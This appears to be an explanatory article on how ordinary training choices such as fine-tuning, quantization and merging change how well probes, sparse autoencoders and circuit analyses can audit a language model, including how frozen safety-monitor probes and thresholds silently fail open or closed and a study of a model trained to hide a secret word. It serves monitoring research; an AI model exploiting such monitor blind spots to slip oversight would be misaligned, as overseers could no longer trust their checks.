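# How ordinary training choices unintentionally change how auditable a model is

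## What it means to audit a model from the inside

A large language model is a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers, transforms those numbers layer by layer, and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Auditing a model means checking what it does and why, usually with a particular risk in mind, such as the model helping with a crime or treating some group of people unfairly. Auditors do much of this work from the outside, by writing prompts and reading the answers. An auditor who has the model's files can also work from the inside, by examining the numbers the model computes between input and output, and researchers have built several tools for this.

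Those instruments depend on how a particular model arranges its information. Developers change that arrangement whenever they change the training data, fine-tune the model, compress it or merge it with another, nearly always for reasons unrelated to auditing. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether these changes make a model harder to read, make it easier to read, or make no difference.

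### Auditability, safety and capability

Auditability is how well an examiner with access to a model's internals can find out what the model represents and why it acts as it does. Full access covers the weights (the numbers that training sets), the activations (the numbers the model computes for a given input) and the gradients (how the output would change if a weight or activation changed slightly). *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a method using a model's internals often indicated substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little.

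*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained a model to keep a secret word, "gold", and then gave an auditor, itself a language model, readouts from the middle layers. One readout was the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer vector directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. Many of the 100 top-scoring tokens were related to gold, including translations into several languages. Another readout listed the 50 most active features, with a short description of each. Several descriptions matched gold directly, and others concerned the colour yellow, precious materials or chemical elements.

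Inspecting a model's internals is worthwhile only if it works better than questioning the model. *Pando* (2026) is a benchmark that tests this. It gives an examiner ten questions and the model's answers, with or without the output of a tool for inspecting the model's internals, and scores how well the examiner predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. When the model explained its decisions faithfully, questioning it worked at least as well as every method that used internals. The internals helped only when the tool isolated the features that drove the decision.

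Auditability is different from both safety and capability. The model with the secret withholds something from its user but is quite easy to read, while a harmless model could be opaque. Similarly capable models can also differ in how auditable they are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares ordinary models with models that predict text about as well but in which most weights are zero. The part of the network needed to perform a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse models.

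Whether an auditor can detect a property also depends on the tool. A tool fitted to the current version of a model can detect a property that one fitted to an earlier version misses, so researchers who claim that a model has "lost" auditability need to specify which tool they mean.

### Activations and probes

For each token, each layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Auditors mostly examine the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that a transformer (the standard design for language models) passes from one layer to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, the residual stream is 4,096 numbers wide. These numbers may not mean anything individually. The working assumption in most internal auditing is that recognisable concepts correspond to directions, called features, in the space of possible activations, and that an activation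 extends further along a feature when more of the concept is present.

A linear probe is the simplest way to look for one. The probe that Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, describes is typical. Its training data are 450 prompts, of which 200 are unsafe and 250 are safe but contain the same alarming words: "How can I kill a person?" against "How can I kill a Python process?" For each prompt one records the activation $x$ at a chosen layer, here averaged over the last eight tokens, and fits an ordinary linear classifier. The fit yields a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$, and the score of any new prompt is

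$$w \cdot x + b.$$

The score rises as $x$ moves along $w$ and does not change when $x$ moves at right angles to $w$, however far it moves.

To turn scores into alarms, the auditor picks a threshold and flags every input that reaches it. Someone who can live with one false alarm in a hundred sets the threshold at the point that 1% of a sample of harmless prompts exceed. That 1% is the false-positive rate. Researchers more often report the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, with means $d'$ spreads apart, then

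$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A separation of one spread gives 0.76, and three spreads give 0.98. The threshold appears nowhere in this formula, so the AUROC cannot reveal a threshold that has gone wrong.

When the model changes, the auditor can apply the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or train a new one on the changed model's activations (a refit probe). The refit probe shows whether a linear classifier can still find the information in those activations.

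### Superposition

A probe needs labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for. Listing everything a model represents is much harder, and one suspected reason is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and a network can use them if it tolerates some interference between features.

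They showed this in a network small enough to understand completely. Each input feature $x_i$ was zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features into fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then computed a reconstruction, $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature.

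The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance, and how many it kept depended on sparsity. When every feature was always present, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Rare features can share directions because they are seldom active at the same time. Suppose the pentagon's arrows all have length 1 and a single feature is active at strength 1. Its two neighbours, 72 degrees away, register cos 72°, or 0.31, although they are inactive. The two arrows on the far side register −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset $b$ can reduce the positive ones, so one active feature causes little error. Errors add up when several features are active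 together. At 90% sparsity, any given pair is active together in 1% of inputs (0.1 × 0.1), compared with all inputs when features are dense.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, put a number on the sharing. The capacity of feature $i$ is the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

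A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has ½. Each of the five features in the pentagon has 0.4, so together they use the two available dimensions. In a toy model, training gave the most important features a whole dimension each, made less important ones share, and left out the least important. The rarer the features were, the wider the range of importance over which sharing was beneficial.

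How often a concept appears and how much it helps the model predict depend on the training data and the training objective. A developer who changes the data could therefore unintentionally change which concepts get a clean direction. But this is an inference from very small networks, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Sparse autoencoders

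If superposition is the trouble, one remedy is to unpack the vector into a longer list in which every feature has its own place. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with a second, much smaller network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation $x$ and rewrites it as a list $f$ of feature values, far longer than $x$ but almost entirely zeros. In the notation of He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*,

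$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder, which works out how strongly each feature is present; the function $\sigma$, for instance ReLU, sets the absent ones to zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, one direction per feature, each weighted by its value in $f$. Training minimises

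$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1.$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the feature values, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features fire but makes the reconstruction less accurate. He and colleagues used a variant that penalises the number of active features directly. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, they built dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features and aimed for 80 or 160 active features per token.

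An SAE can reconstruct activations inaccurately, or its features can be hard to interpret. Researchers test the reconstruction by measuring what share of the variation in the activations it captures, or by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. To test whether features could be interpreted, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe a feature from samples of text and then predict, from the description alone, where else the feature would fire. They also examined individual features by hand. One fired only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to "s" as the next token.

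Once the dictionary exists, an auditor wants to know whether it still applies after the model has changed. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measures this as feature survival. It keeps the SAE fixed, runs the same tokens through the original and changed models, and correlates each feature's values across the two. A feature survives if its correlation is above 0.9, is degraded if it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if it is below 0.5. The measure includes only features that fired on more than one token in a thousand in the original model. Other researchers train a second dictionary on the changed model and look for matching features. The correlation has a limitation similar to the AUROC's. It doesn't detect uniform changes in strength, so a feature that fires at half its original strength on every token still has a perfect correlation.

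### Circuits

Probes and dictionaries show what a model represents. To find out why it produces a given answer, researchers look for a circuit, the set of components and connections in the network that carries out the behaviour. *MechRL* (2026) describes the network in the usual way, as a graph whose nodes are the model's components and whose edges carry the output of one component to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still used as a standard test subject, has roughly 32,000 edges.

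A favourite task is to complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". The model should prefer "Bob". To test a candidate circuit, the researcher prepares a corrupted version of the sentence with the names swapped, runs the model on the clean version, and overwrites every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. This is activation patching. Whatever preference for "Bob" remains must come from the circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) scores a circuit of $k$ edges by its faithfulness,

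$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})},$$

where $Y$ is the strength of the preference. Suppose it is 3 on the clean sentence and −1 on the corrupted one. A circuit that yields 2.4 by itself then has a faithfulness of 3.4/4, or 85%.

Circuit size is the smallest $k$ that reaches a set faithfulness, and a smaller size means a clearer circuit. Sizes are comparable only at the same faithfulness target, since nearly any circuit must be larger to reach 95% than 85%. Published circuits vary widely in size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) lists 963 edges for the name task, 235 for comparing years and 24 for completing a Python docstring. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, avoids choosing a target by measuring the area under the whole faithfulness curve.

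A circuit can be highly faithful even if the network has a second route to the same answer elsewhere. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore also measures completeness, by switching off the circuit and checking that the behaviour collapses. Switching off a component can mean replacing its output with zero, with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt, and the choice can affect which circuit looks best.

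### What an update can do to a frozen probe

A hypothetical model with two dimensions shows how these measures can diverge. The activations of harmless prompts form a Gaussian cloud around (0, 0), and those of harmful prompts form a cloud of the same shape around (3, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best probe has $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so the score is the first coordinate. Its AUROC is 0.983, and a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The developer then updates the model without changing the probe or threshold.

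| What the update does | AUROC, frozen probe | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC, refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Shifts every activation by (1, 0) | 0.983 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 |
| Rotates the class direction by 30° | 0.967 | 1% | 61% | 0.983 |
| Erases the distinction | 0.5 | 1% | 1% | 0.5 |

In the shift, every score rises by 1. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC, but the probe flags nine times as many harmless prompts. If every score fell by 1 instead, there would be almost no false alarms, but the probe would catch only 37% of harmful prompts, which is worse for safety. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores fixes either problem. Something similar happens in practice. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze probes and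 thresholds across 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their main comparisons.

The 30-degree rotation moves the harmful cloud to (2.6, 1.5). It is as far from the harmless cloud as before, but the frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, and along that axis the distance has shrunk from 3 to 2.6. The remaining fraction, 87%, is the cosine of the angle. At 60 degrees, half the separation remains and the AUROC is 0.86. At 90 degrees, the frozen probe does no better than chance, although a refit probe would still score 0.983. Tsatsos, who derives the cosine rule, treats it only as a reference point, because real activations need not form round clouds, and measured rotations do not follow it closely.

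Erasure moves the harmful cloud on top of the harmless one, so no linear probe can separate them. An auditor can't distinguish this from a 90-degree rotation using the frozen probe's AUROC alone, but can by refitting the probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tests real updates this way, scoring the new activations with the unchanged probe and then training fresh probes to see how much of the lost performance they recover. Shift and rotation are both forms of drift, which changes how the model represents the information without removing it. The auditor can correct for drift by refitting the probe, but a new linear probe can't recover the distinction after erasure.

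### Where developers make the choices

Such changes can happen at every stage of a model's development. In pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, developers choose the mixture of data and the regularization, meaning penalties and constraints such as a penalty on large weights. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good answers, often through LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well under a rule or that a human judge prefers. In distillation, developers train one model on text that a stronger one generated; the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models that Tsatsos examined were fine-tuned on 800,000 such samples. Merging combines the weights of separately trained models, or adds a LoRA add-on's weights to the original ones. Finally, developers can compress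 the model through quantization, which rounds the weights from 16 bits to 8, 4 or fewer, or pruning, which sets some of them to zero.

Companies take all of these steps for cost or performance reasons, such as quantizing a model to serve it more cheaply or fine-tuning it to suit a customer, and they judge the results by those goals. Duan notes in the quantization paper that developers typically accept a compressed model if its perplexity (its average surprise at real text) or its benchmark accuracy stays close to the original's, and that they rarely test whether compression preserved the internal features. The people who maintain the probe may not even choose when the model changes. Shire and Kim start from a deployer whose model is replaced by a release it did not schedule.

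Unlike a saboteur who trains a model to evade a monitor, a developer who rounds weights to save memory has no reason to study the monitor. If the rounding leaves a probe mismatched with the model's internal representations, the probe keeps producing scores that look like the old ones, so the developer may not notice that the model has become harder to audit.

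## Three views on whether routine training choices matter

Researchers who have measured how routine updates affect auditing tools reach conclusions that seem to conflict. Some warn that the tools fail without anyone noticing. Others report that a tool fitted to one model works almost as well on its successors. Still others treat auditability as something training produces, so developers could have more of it if they accepted the trade-offs. These views do not divide researchers into separate groups, and some of Duan's results support the second view better than the first.

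### Erosion: the tool fits a model that is no longer in use

The case that routine choices erode auditability rests on how auditors and developers work:

1. Auditors fit a probe or a feature dictionary to one version of a model.
2. Developers deploy another version, after fine-tuning, merging or compressing the first.
3. Developers approve the new version on its behaviour, such as its perplexity or its benchmark scores.
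4. Behaviour can stay the same while the internal representations change.

A tool can therefore stop working even though the new model passes every test the developer runs.

Duan's paper on activation monitors describes an "implicit contract" in which anyone who keeps using a frozen probe assumes that the updated model still represents the property as the old one did. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Duan's quantization paper provides the clearest support for it. Rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to 7 bits improved its perplexity, yet 18.7% of its active dictionary features no longer closely followed their original pattern. A developer who chose the bit-width by perplexity would have thought the compressed model slightly better than the original.

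Shire and Kim apply the argument to thresholds. An operator who set a probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts still assumes that rate after the model changes. They say the probe "fails closed" if it now flags at least twice as many harmless prompts, and "fails open" if it flags half as many or fewer. Users may complain when their harmless requests are blocked, but probably nobody will complain about a probe that has become too permissive.

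None of this implies that the new model is inherently harder to read. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization, while Shire and Kim recommend running stored harmless prompts through the new model and remeasuring the false-positive rate. Both remedies assume that the auditor can repair the tool. On this view, the tool matches the new model less well, so the auditor can find out less until someone checks.

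### Carry-over: successors keep most of the representation

The opposing argument is that fine-tuning, compression, and distillation into an existing base model all begin with trained weights. If the base model already separates harmful from harmless requests, further training does not need to build that distinction again.

Tsatsos's preserved-representation assumption is that a successor represents harmful requests so similarly to its base model that the base model's probe can still detect them. Tsatsos cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly kept existing computations and added to them. But a model could keep most of a representation and still shift it too far for a fixed classifier, so Tsatsos tested the assumption directly. Across eight successors of four base models, the change in the frozen probe's AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

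If the assumption holds, auditors save a lot of work. For each release, refitting a probe means collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and training again, and training a feature dictionary takes far more compute. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, found that a dictionary from the original model interpreted a pruned model only slightly worse than a dictionary trained on the pruned model. They conclude that auditors can avoid training a new one.

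Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined whether quantizing a model to 8 or 4 bits changes its internals enough to discourage developers from doing it. They found no drastic change, though the effects varied by model and task. For example, the number of "dead" neurons, which stay near zero on every input, barely changed. This is weaker evidence for reusing tools than the other two results, because the count can stay constant while the remaining neurons respond to different things.

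### Auditability as a product of training

The first two views concern how much of the original model's readability survives, using that model as the baseline, while the third concerns where that readability came from. Training determines how a model arranges its concepts, and developers make many of the choices that affect this without auditors in mind. Ordinary training lets a network spread a concept over many neurons, and filtering the data makes some concepts rare. Since developers could choose otherwise, no training recipe is neutral, and even the usual one sets how auditable the model is.

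OpenAI researchers made one such choice in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most weights to zero during training, which left each neuron with few connections and produced the small circuits described earlier. But at a fixed total size, a sparser model predicts text less well. These models are also so inefficient to train and run that the researchers call them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

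Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that the choice of pretraining data matters. Developers usually filter toxic text out of this data, which may leave the model with a poorly separated concept of toxicity. When the researchers added posts from the forum 4chan, probes detected toxicity more accurately, but the base model also wrote more toxic text. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile because the toxicity was then easier to remove.

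Neither of these is a routine choice. Making nearly all of a model's weights zero is deliberate, and Li and colleagues advise against their largest dose of 4chan, a quarter of the pretraining data. The argument applies to unintentional effects only if more ordinary variations in training also matter. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that they do. They used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and tuned the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. How well auditing tools could identify a quirk still depended heavily on the training method.

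### Doubts about the instruments

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still reject the conclusions, because the tools may be too unreliable to show a trend. In the quantization paper, Duan cites evidence that sparse autoencoders trained on identical data learn substantially different features when only the random seed differs, and that the features also depend on the sparsity setting. Duan therefore keeps one dictionary of features fixed and changes only the model. Running the unmodified model twice gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the procedure doesn't create drift. But this check doesn't establish that the features in the dictionary are concepts the model uses, and if many of them are artifacts of the random seed, it matters less whether they survive changes to the model.

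At their default threshold, Tsatsos's base-model probes flagged roughly a third of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A probe that partly detects alarming language might transfer well because every successor represents such language in much the same way. That transfer would reveal less about how successors represent harm.

Szablewski and colleagues found that auditors struggled to identify the planted quirks with several tools, even when comparing the model with the original, which is often impossible for real models. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. If different tools give different answers about which of two models is more readable, readability may not be a single quantity, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose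 a training recipe for its auditability. The erosion argument is less affected, since it requires only that one tool in actual use has got worse.

### Results that measure different things

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions.

| Question | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do harmful prompts still score above harmless ones? | Frozen probe | Almost as well as before (Tsatsos); often less well after fine-tuning (Duan) |
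| Does the threshold still give the intended false-positive rate? | Frozen probe and threshold | Often not (Shire and Kim) |
| Can a linear classifier still find the information? | Refit probe | Usually (Duan) |
| Can the old dictionary rebuild the new activations? | Frozen dictionary | Yes, slightly less accurately (Gupte and colleagues) |
| Does each feature fire where it did before? | Frozen dictionary | Many follow their old pattern only loosely after coarse rounding (Duan) |

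The first two questions can have opposite answers for the same update. Tsatsos, and separately Shire and Kim, examined the step from Llama-3.1-8B to its instruction-tuned version, using different probes and prompts. Tsatsos's probe ranked prompts about as well after the update as before. Shire and Kim's threshold flagged, on average, at least twice as many harmless prompts after the update. Shire and Kim also applied criteria for AUROC loss from Duan's work to their 18 main comparisons, and none counted as stale, so their data on ranking are consistent with the carry-over view.

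The two dictionary results are compatible as well. Gupte and colleagues tested how accurately the old dictionary could rebuild the pruned model's activations, without comparing those activations to the original model's. A feature that fired on "gold" before pruning and on "silver" afterward would fail Duan's survival test, but the dictionary might still rebuild the new activations well.

Reconstruction also gives little weight to weak features. If an activation consists of one feature at strength 10 and ten features at strength 1, all at right angles, its squared length is 100 + 10 = 110. A reconstruction that omits all ten weak features has a squared error of 10, so it captures 91% of the squared length while missing ten of the eleven features. This matters because Duan found that features with weak peak activations were the most likely to degrade under quantization.

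### Where the views part

The first two views disagree less about whether fine-tuning causes drift or erasure than their conclusions suggest. Duan found that freshly trained probes recovered nearly all the lost performance and concluded that fine-tuning mostly causes drift, which is close to what Tsatsos assumes. They differ on how often drift is large enough to break a frozen probe. This may depend partly on what the probe detects. The most stable of Duan's four monitors used XSTest, the same set of alarming-sounding prompts that Tsatsos used for training.

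How quickly a probe goes out of date depends partly on its design. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard probes tested on XSTest lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after a small Qwen model was briefly fine-tuned on refusals. "Anchored" probes, which describe an activation by its distance from a set of reference examples, lost much less when they used the global version of the method. Shire and Kim, whose own fine-tuning runs caused smaller losses, say they cannot explain the difference. Erasure under an ordinary training choice would be more serious than any of these cases.

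Developers commonly rely on behaviour as a check, but few of these researchers would defend it as sufficient. Singh and Sajjad, whose findings favour carry-over, looked inside quantized models because they thought accuracy on a few tasks gave an incomplete picture. It remains unclear how much an unnoticed internal change affects an audit. Duan measured whether features kept their pattern but did not test whether an audit based on them would reach a wrong conclusion. Behaviour can also change while readability appears steady. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found that, in one reinforcement-learning run on code, a model's recall of information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, with no detectable trend in the accuracy of refit probes.

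The carry-over view rests largely on evidence from compression and supervised fine-tuning, and heavier training could undermine it. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed from their base models, so testing them would not show whether a probe survives change. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared probe directions across the training stages of Olmo, a family of fully open models, and found that the early supervised stage moved the direction far more than later training did. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and in the final reasoning model were within 4 degrees of one another, while the base model's direction was about 44 degrees away in the smaller model and 34 in the larger. Longer reinforcement learning might still have a different effect, and a stable probe direction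 does not rule out changes in the circuits that use it.

The remaining dispute is whether developers can steer these effects. Routine training can improve readability without anyone intending it. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that newly fitted probes for truth made fewer errors on OLMo-3 after post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. The same update could thus make an old probe worse and a new one better. To steer readability deliberately, developers would need a training choice whose benefit holds across tools and models. The inconsistent rankings that Szablewski and colleagues found are evidence against such a choice, at least among the methods they compared. The weight-sparse and toxic-data experiments give reasons to expect a benefit, but researchers measured readability mainly by circuit size in the first and by probe accuracy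 in the second. Neither establishes whether a sparse model is also easier to probe, or whether a model trained on toxic text also has clearer circuits.

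## Fine-tuning: is the signal lost, or does the probe go out of date?

Fine-tuning did by far the most damage of the routine updates that Duan applied to models with frozen probes. In nearly half of the tests, the old probe separated the two classes noticeably less well on the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning erased the signal, the model itself has become less auditable, but if the signal only drifted, the auditor just needs a new probe.

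### How adapters change a model

All the fine-tuning in Duan's benchmark used low-rank adapters (LoRA). Suppose one step in a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it: $A$, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Apart from a constant that scales the adapter's contribution, the output becomes

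$$Wx + BAx.$$

Together, $A$ and $B$ contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as $W$. Because $A$ first reduces $x$ to 16 numbers, the adapter can change the output along only 16 directions. This small change could still disrupt a probe, because training determines the directions, and later layers, which usually have adapters of their own, receive the altered output.

A developer can keep the adapter separate and compute $BAx$ at run time, so that one copy of the base model serves many customers with different adapters. Alternatively, the developer can merge the adapter by computing $W + BA$ once and storing the result. Apart from rounding, both give the same output. QLoRA reduces the memory needed for training. The developer rounds $W$ to 4 bits, then trains a higher-precision adapter on top of the rounded weights. A QLoRA model therefore differs from the original in both the rounding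 and the adapter.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan published the benchmark in June 2026. It uses two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B-it from Google and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, and probes for four properties of a prompt:

- **Harmfulness**, with labels from WildGuardMix, a public set of harmful and harmless prompts.
- **Personal data**, meaning whether the text contains concrete personal details.
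- **Refusal**, which contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe but alarming ones.
- **High stakes**, with artificial pairs of requests that share a topic but differ in how much depends on the answer.

Each dataset had at most 1,000 examples, 70% of them for training. Linear probes read the residual stream at the last prompt token, at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. At each layer, Duan trained five probes on different random subsets of the training examples to see how much the choice of examples mattered.

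Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters that Duan trained, one for general instruction following, one for safety and refusals, and one for rewriting text to remove personal data. Three more were merged versions of those adapters, and the last was a QLoRA adapter for safety. Duan calls each combination of model, property, update, layer and random seed a cell. The full grid has 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 cells. Gemma lacked public checkpoints for three kinds of quantization, which left 2,520 cells.

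Duan set the criteria for damage before the full run. A drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 counted as large, and a probe counted as unusable if its final AUROC was below 0.70, regardless of its starting score. Only probes that scored at least 0.75 on the original model were included, and every probe in the completed cells met that threshold.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells with a large drop | Cells with an unusable probe |
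|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, applied at run time | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 13.75% |

Quantization without fine-tuning caused large drops in about 2% of cells and left no probe unusable. The contrast doesn't depend on the exact cutoff. Duan tried values from 0.03 to 0.07, and the rate for every kind of adapter stayed above 35%.

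The evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests, because all 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four for each model, which Duan read at many layers with many probes. The percentages describe those adapters well, but another developer's adapter could behave differently. As a partial check, Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between them. The results are therefore unlikely to be due to a single unusual training run, but the check doesn't cover different training data or a longer run.

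Merging the adapter made no practical difference. Across matched cells, the median difference between a merged adapter and the same adapter applied at run time was zero, and only three cells showed a large drop with one but not the other. The algebra predicts this, and it means the change in the weights caused the damage, however the developer serves the model.

The higher figure for QLoRA is harder to interpret. Duan trained LoRA adapters for three purposes but a QLoRA adapter only for safety, so the two rates differ in training data as well as method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* allows a fairer comparison because it applied both methods to the same refusal examples. With 256 examples, an XSTest probe on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.048 of AUROC under QLoRA and 0.081 under LoRA. With 512 examples, it lost 0.058 under QLoRA and 0.051 under LoRA.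 On Qwen2.5-3B, the loss was slightly larger under LoRA with 256 examples and under QLoRA with 512. Any extra damage from training on rounded weights is too small or too inconsistent to see in these results.

### Which probes failed

How often probes had large drops depended as much on the property being probed as on the update. Across all twelve updates, the personal-data probes had large drops in 57% of cells, the harmfulness probes in 36%, the high-stakes probes in 21% and the refusal probes in 8%.

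These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells were quantized models, which account for only about 16 of the benchmark's 768 large drops. Personal-data probes had 360 large drops. Even if all 16 were among them, at least 344 must fall within the 420 fine-tuning cells for these probes, a rate of 82% or more. For refusal probes, the rate is at most 12%. Personal-data probes also make up more than three quarters of the unusable probes.

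Some of this gap comes from the criteria. Before any update, the median AUROC was 0.85 for personal data and 0.993 for refusal, so a personal-data probe started much closer to 0.70. How much class separation a 0.05 loss represents also depends on the starting AUROC. If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a fall from 0.993 to 0.943 removes about 36% of the separation, while a fall from 0.85 to 0.80 removes only about 19%.

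Measuring the loss as a share of separation narrows the gap between personal data and refusal but doesn't close it. The median fall in AUROC was 0.089 for personal data and 0.005 for refusal, a ratio of 17 to 1. From the median starting scores, those falls remove about 31% and 8% of the separation, a ratio of roughly 4 to 1.

Duan offers two explanations for the fragility of the personal-data probes. The first is that whether a text contains specific personal details is a narrow property, which the model may represent along weak directions that training easily disturbs. The second is that one of the adapters retrained how the model handles exactly this kind of text. This overlap in subject can't fully explain the fragility, because in a smaller set of tests that included both safety and privacy tuning, the personal-data probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 of AUROC under every update. Subject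 matter still seems to have some effect, since the harmfulness probes barely changed under the privacy adapter and got worse mainly under the safety adapters.

Refusal probes mostly kept working after safety tuning, even though that tuning changes how a model refuses. They may still not be safe to reuse, because refusal probes on Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.05 to 0.08 in the matched comparison, which used the same model and the same XSTest prompts as Duan's. The ranking of the four properties may therefore depend on the fine-tuning data.

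### What a refit probe recovers

To test whether the information was lost, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells and measured how much of the lost AUROC they recovered. For example, if a probe's AUROC falls from 0.950 on the original model to 0.850 after the update, and a new probe reaches 0.948, the new probe has recovered 0.098 of the lost 0.100, or 98%. The median recovery across the cells was 98.1%.

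Recovery near 100% suggests that the signal drifted, because if it had been erased, a new linear probe would have done no better than the old one. Duan also restored frozen probes without labels by mapping the new activations back towards the old ones. This would have been impossible if the distinction had disappeared.

Other refits gave similar results, and in several the information was slightly easier to read after training. Tsatsos compared a probe fitted to each successor with one fitted to its base model, and the successor's own probe scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. Shire and Kim refitted probes across the layers of many updated models and found a median change of +0.002. The median was positive in all eight of their sweeps from a base model to an instruction-tuned one. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* found that truth probes improved on both the 7B and 32B OLMo-3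 models, whether the probes had few labels or many.

The case for drift is strong, at least for supervised and instruction tuning. But Duan refit probes in only a small fraction of the cells, and although median recovery was 98%, it could be much lower in some of them. The worst cases matter most to an auditor, who wants to know whether any update erased a signal.

A refit probe could also recover its score by using a different cue, such as the wording of the prompts. Tsatsos trained a classifier on only the characters in each prompt, and it reached an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest, even though the two classes have matched wording. The activation probes scored 0.878 to 0.931. On another benchmark, OR-Bench, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes 0.669 to 0.840, so the weakest of the four probes barely beat the text classifier. Any usable language model has to represent the words of its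 prompt, so if fine-tuning weakened only the model's concept of harm, a refit probe would still recover part of its accuracy from the words. An auditor who wants to rule this out needs to compare the refit probe with a text classifier on the same prompts.

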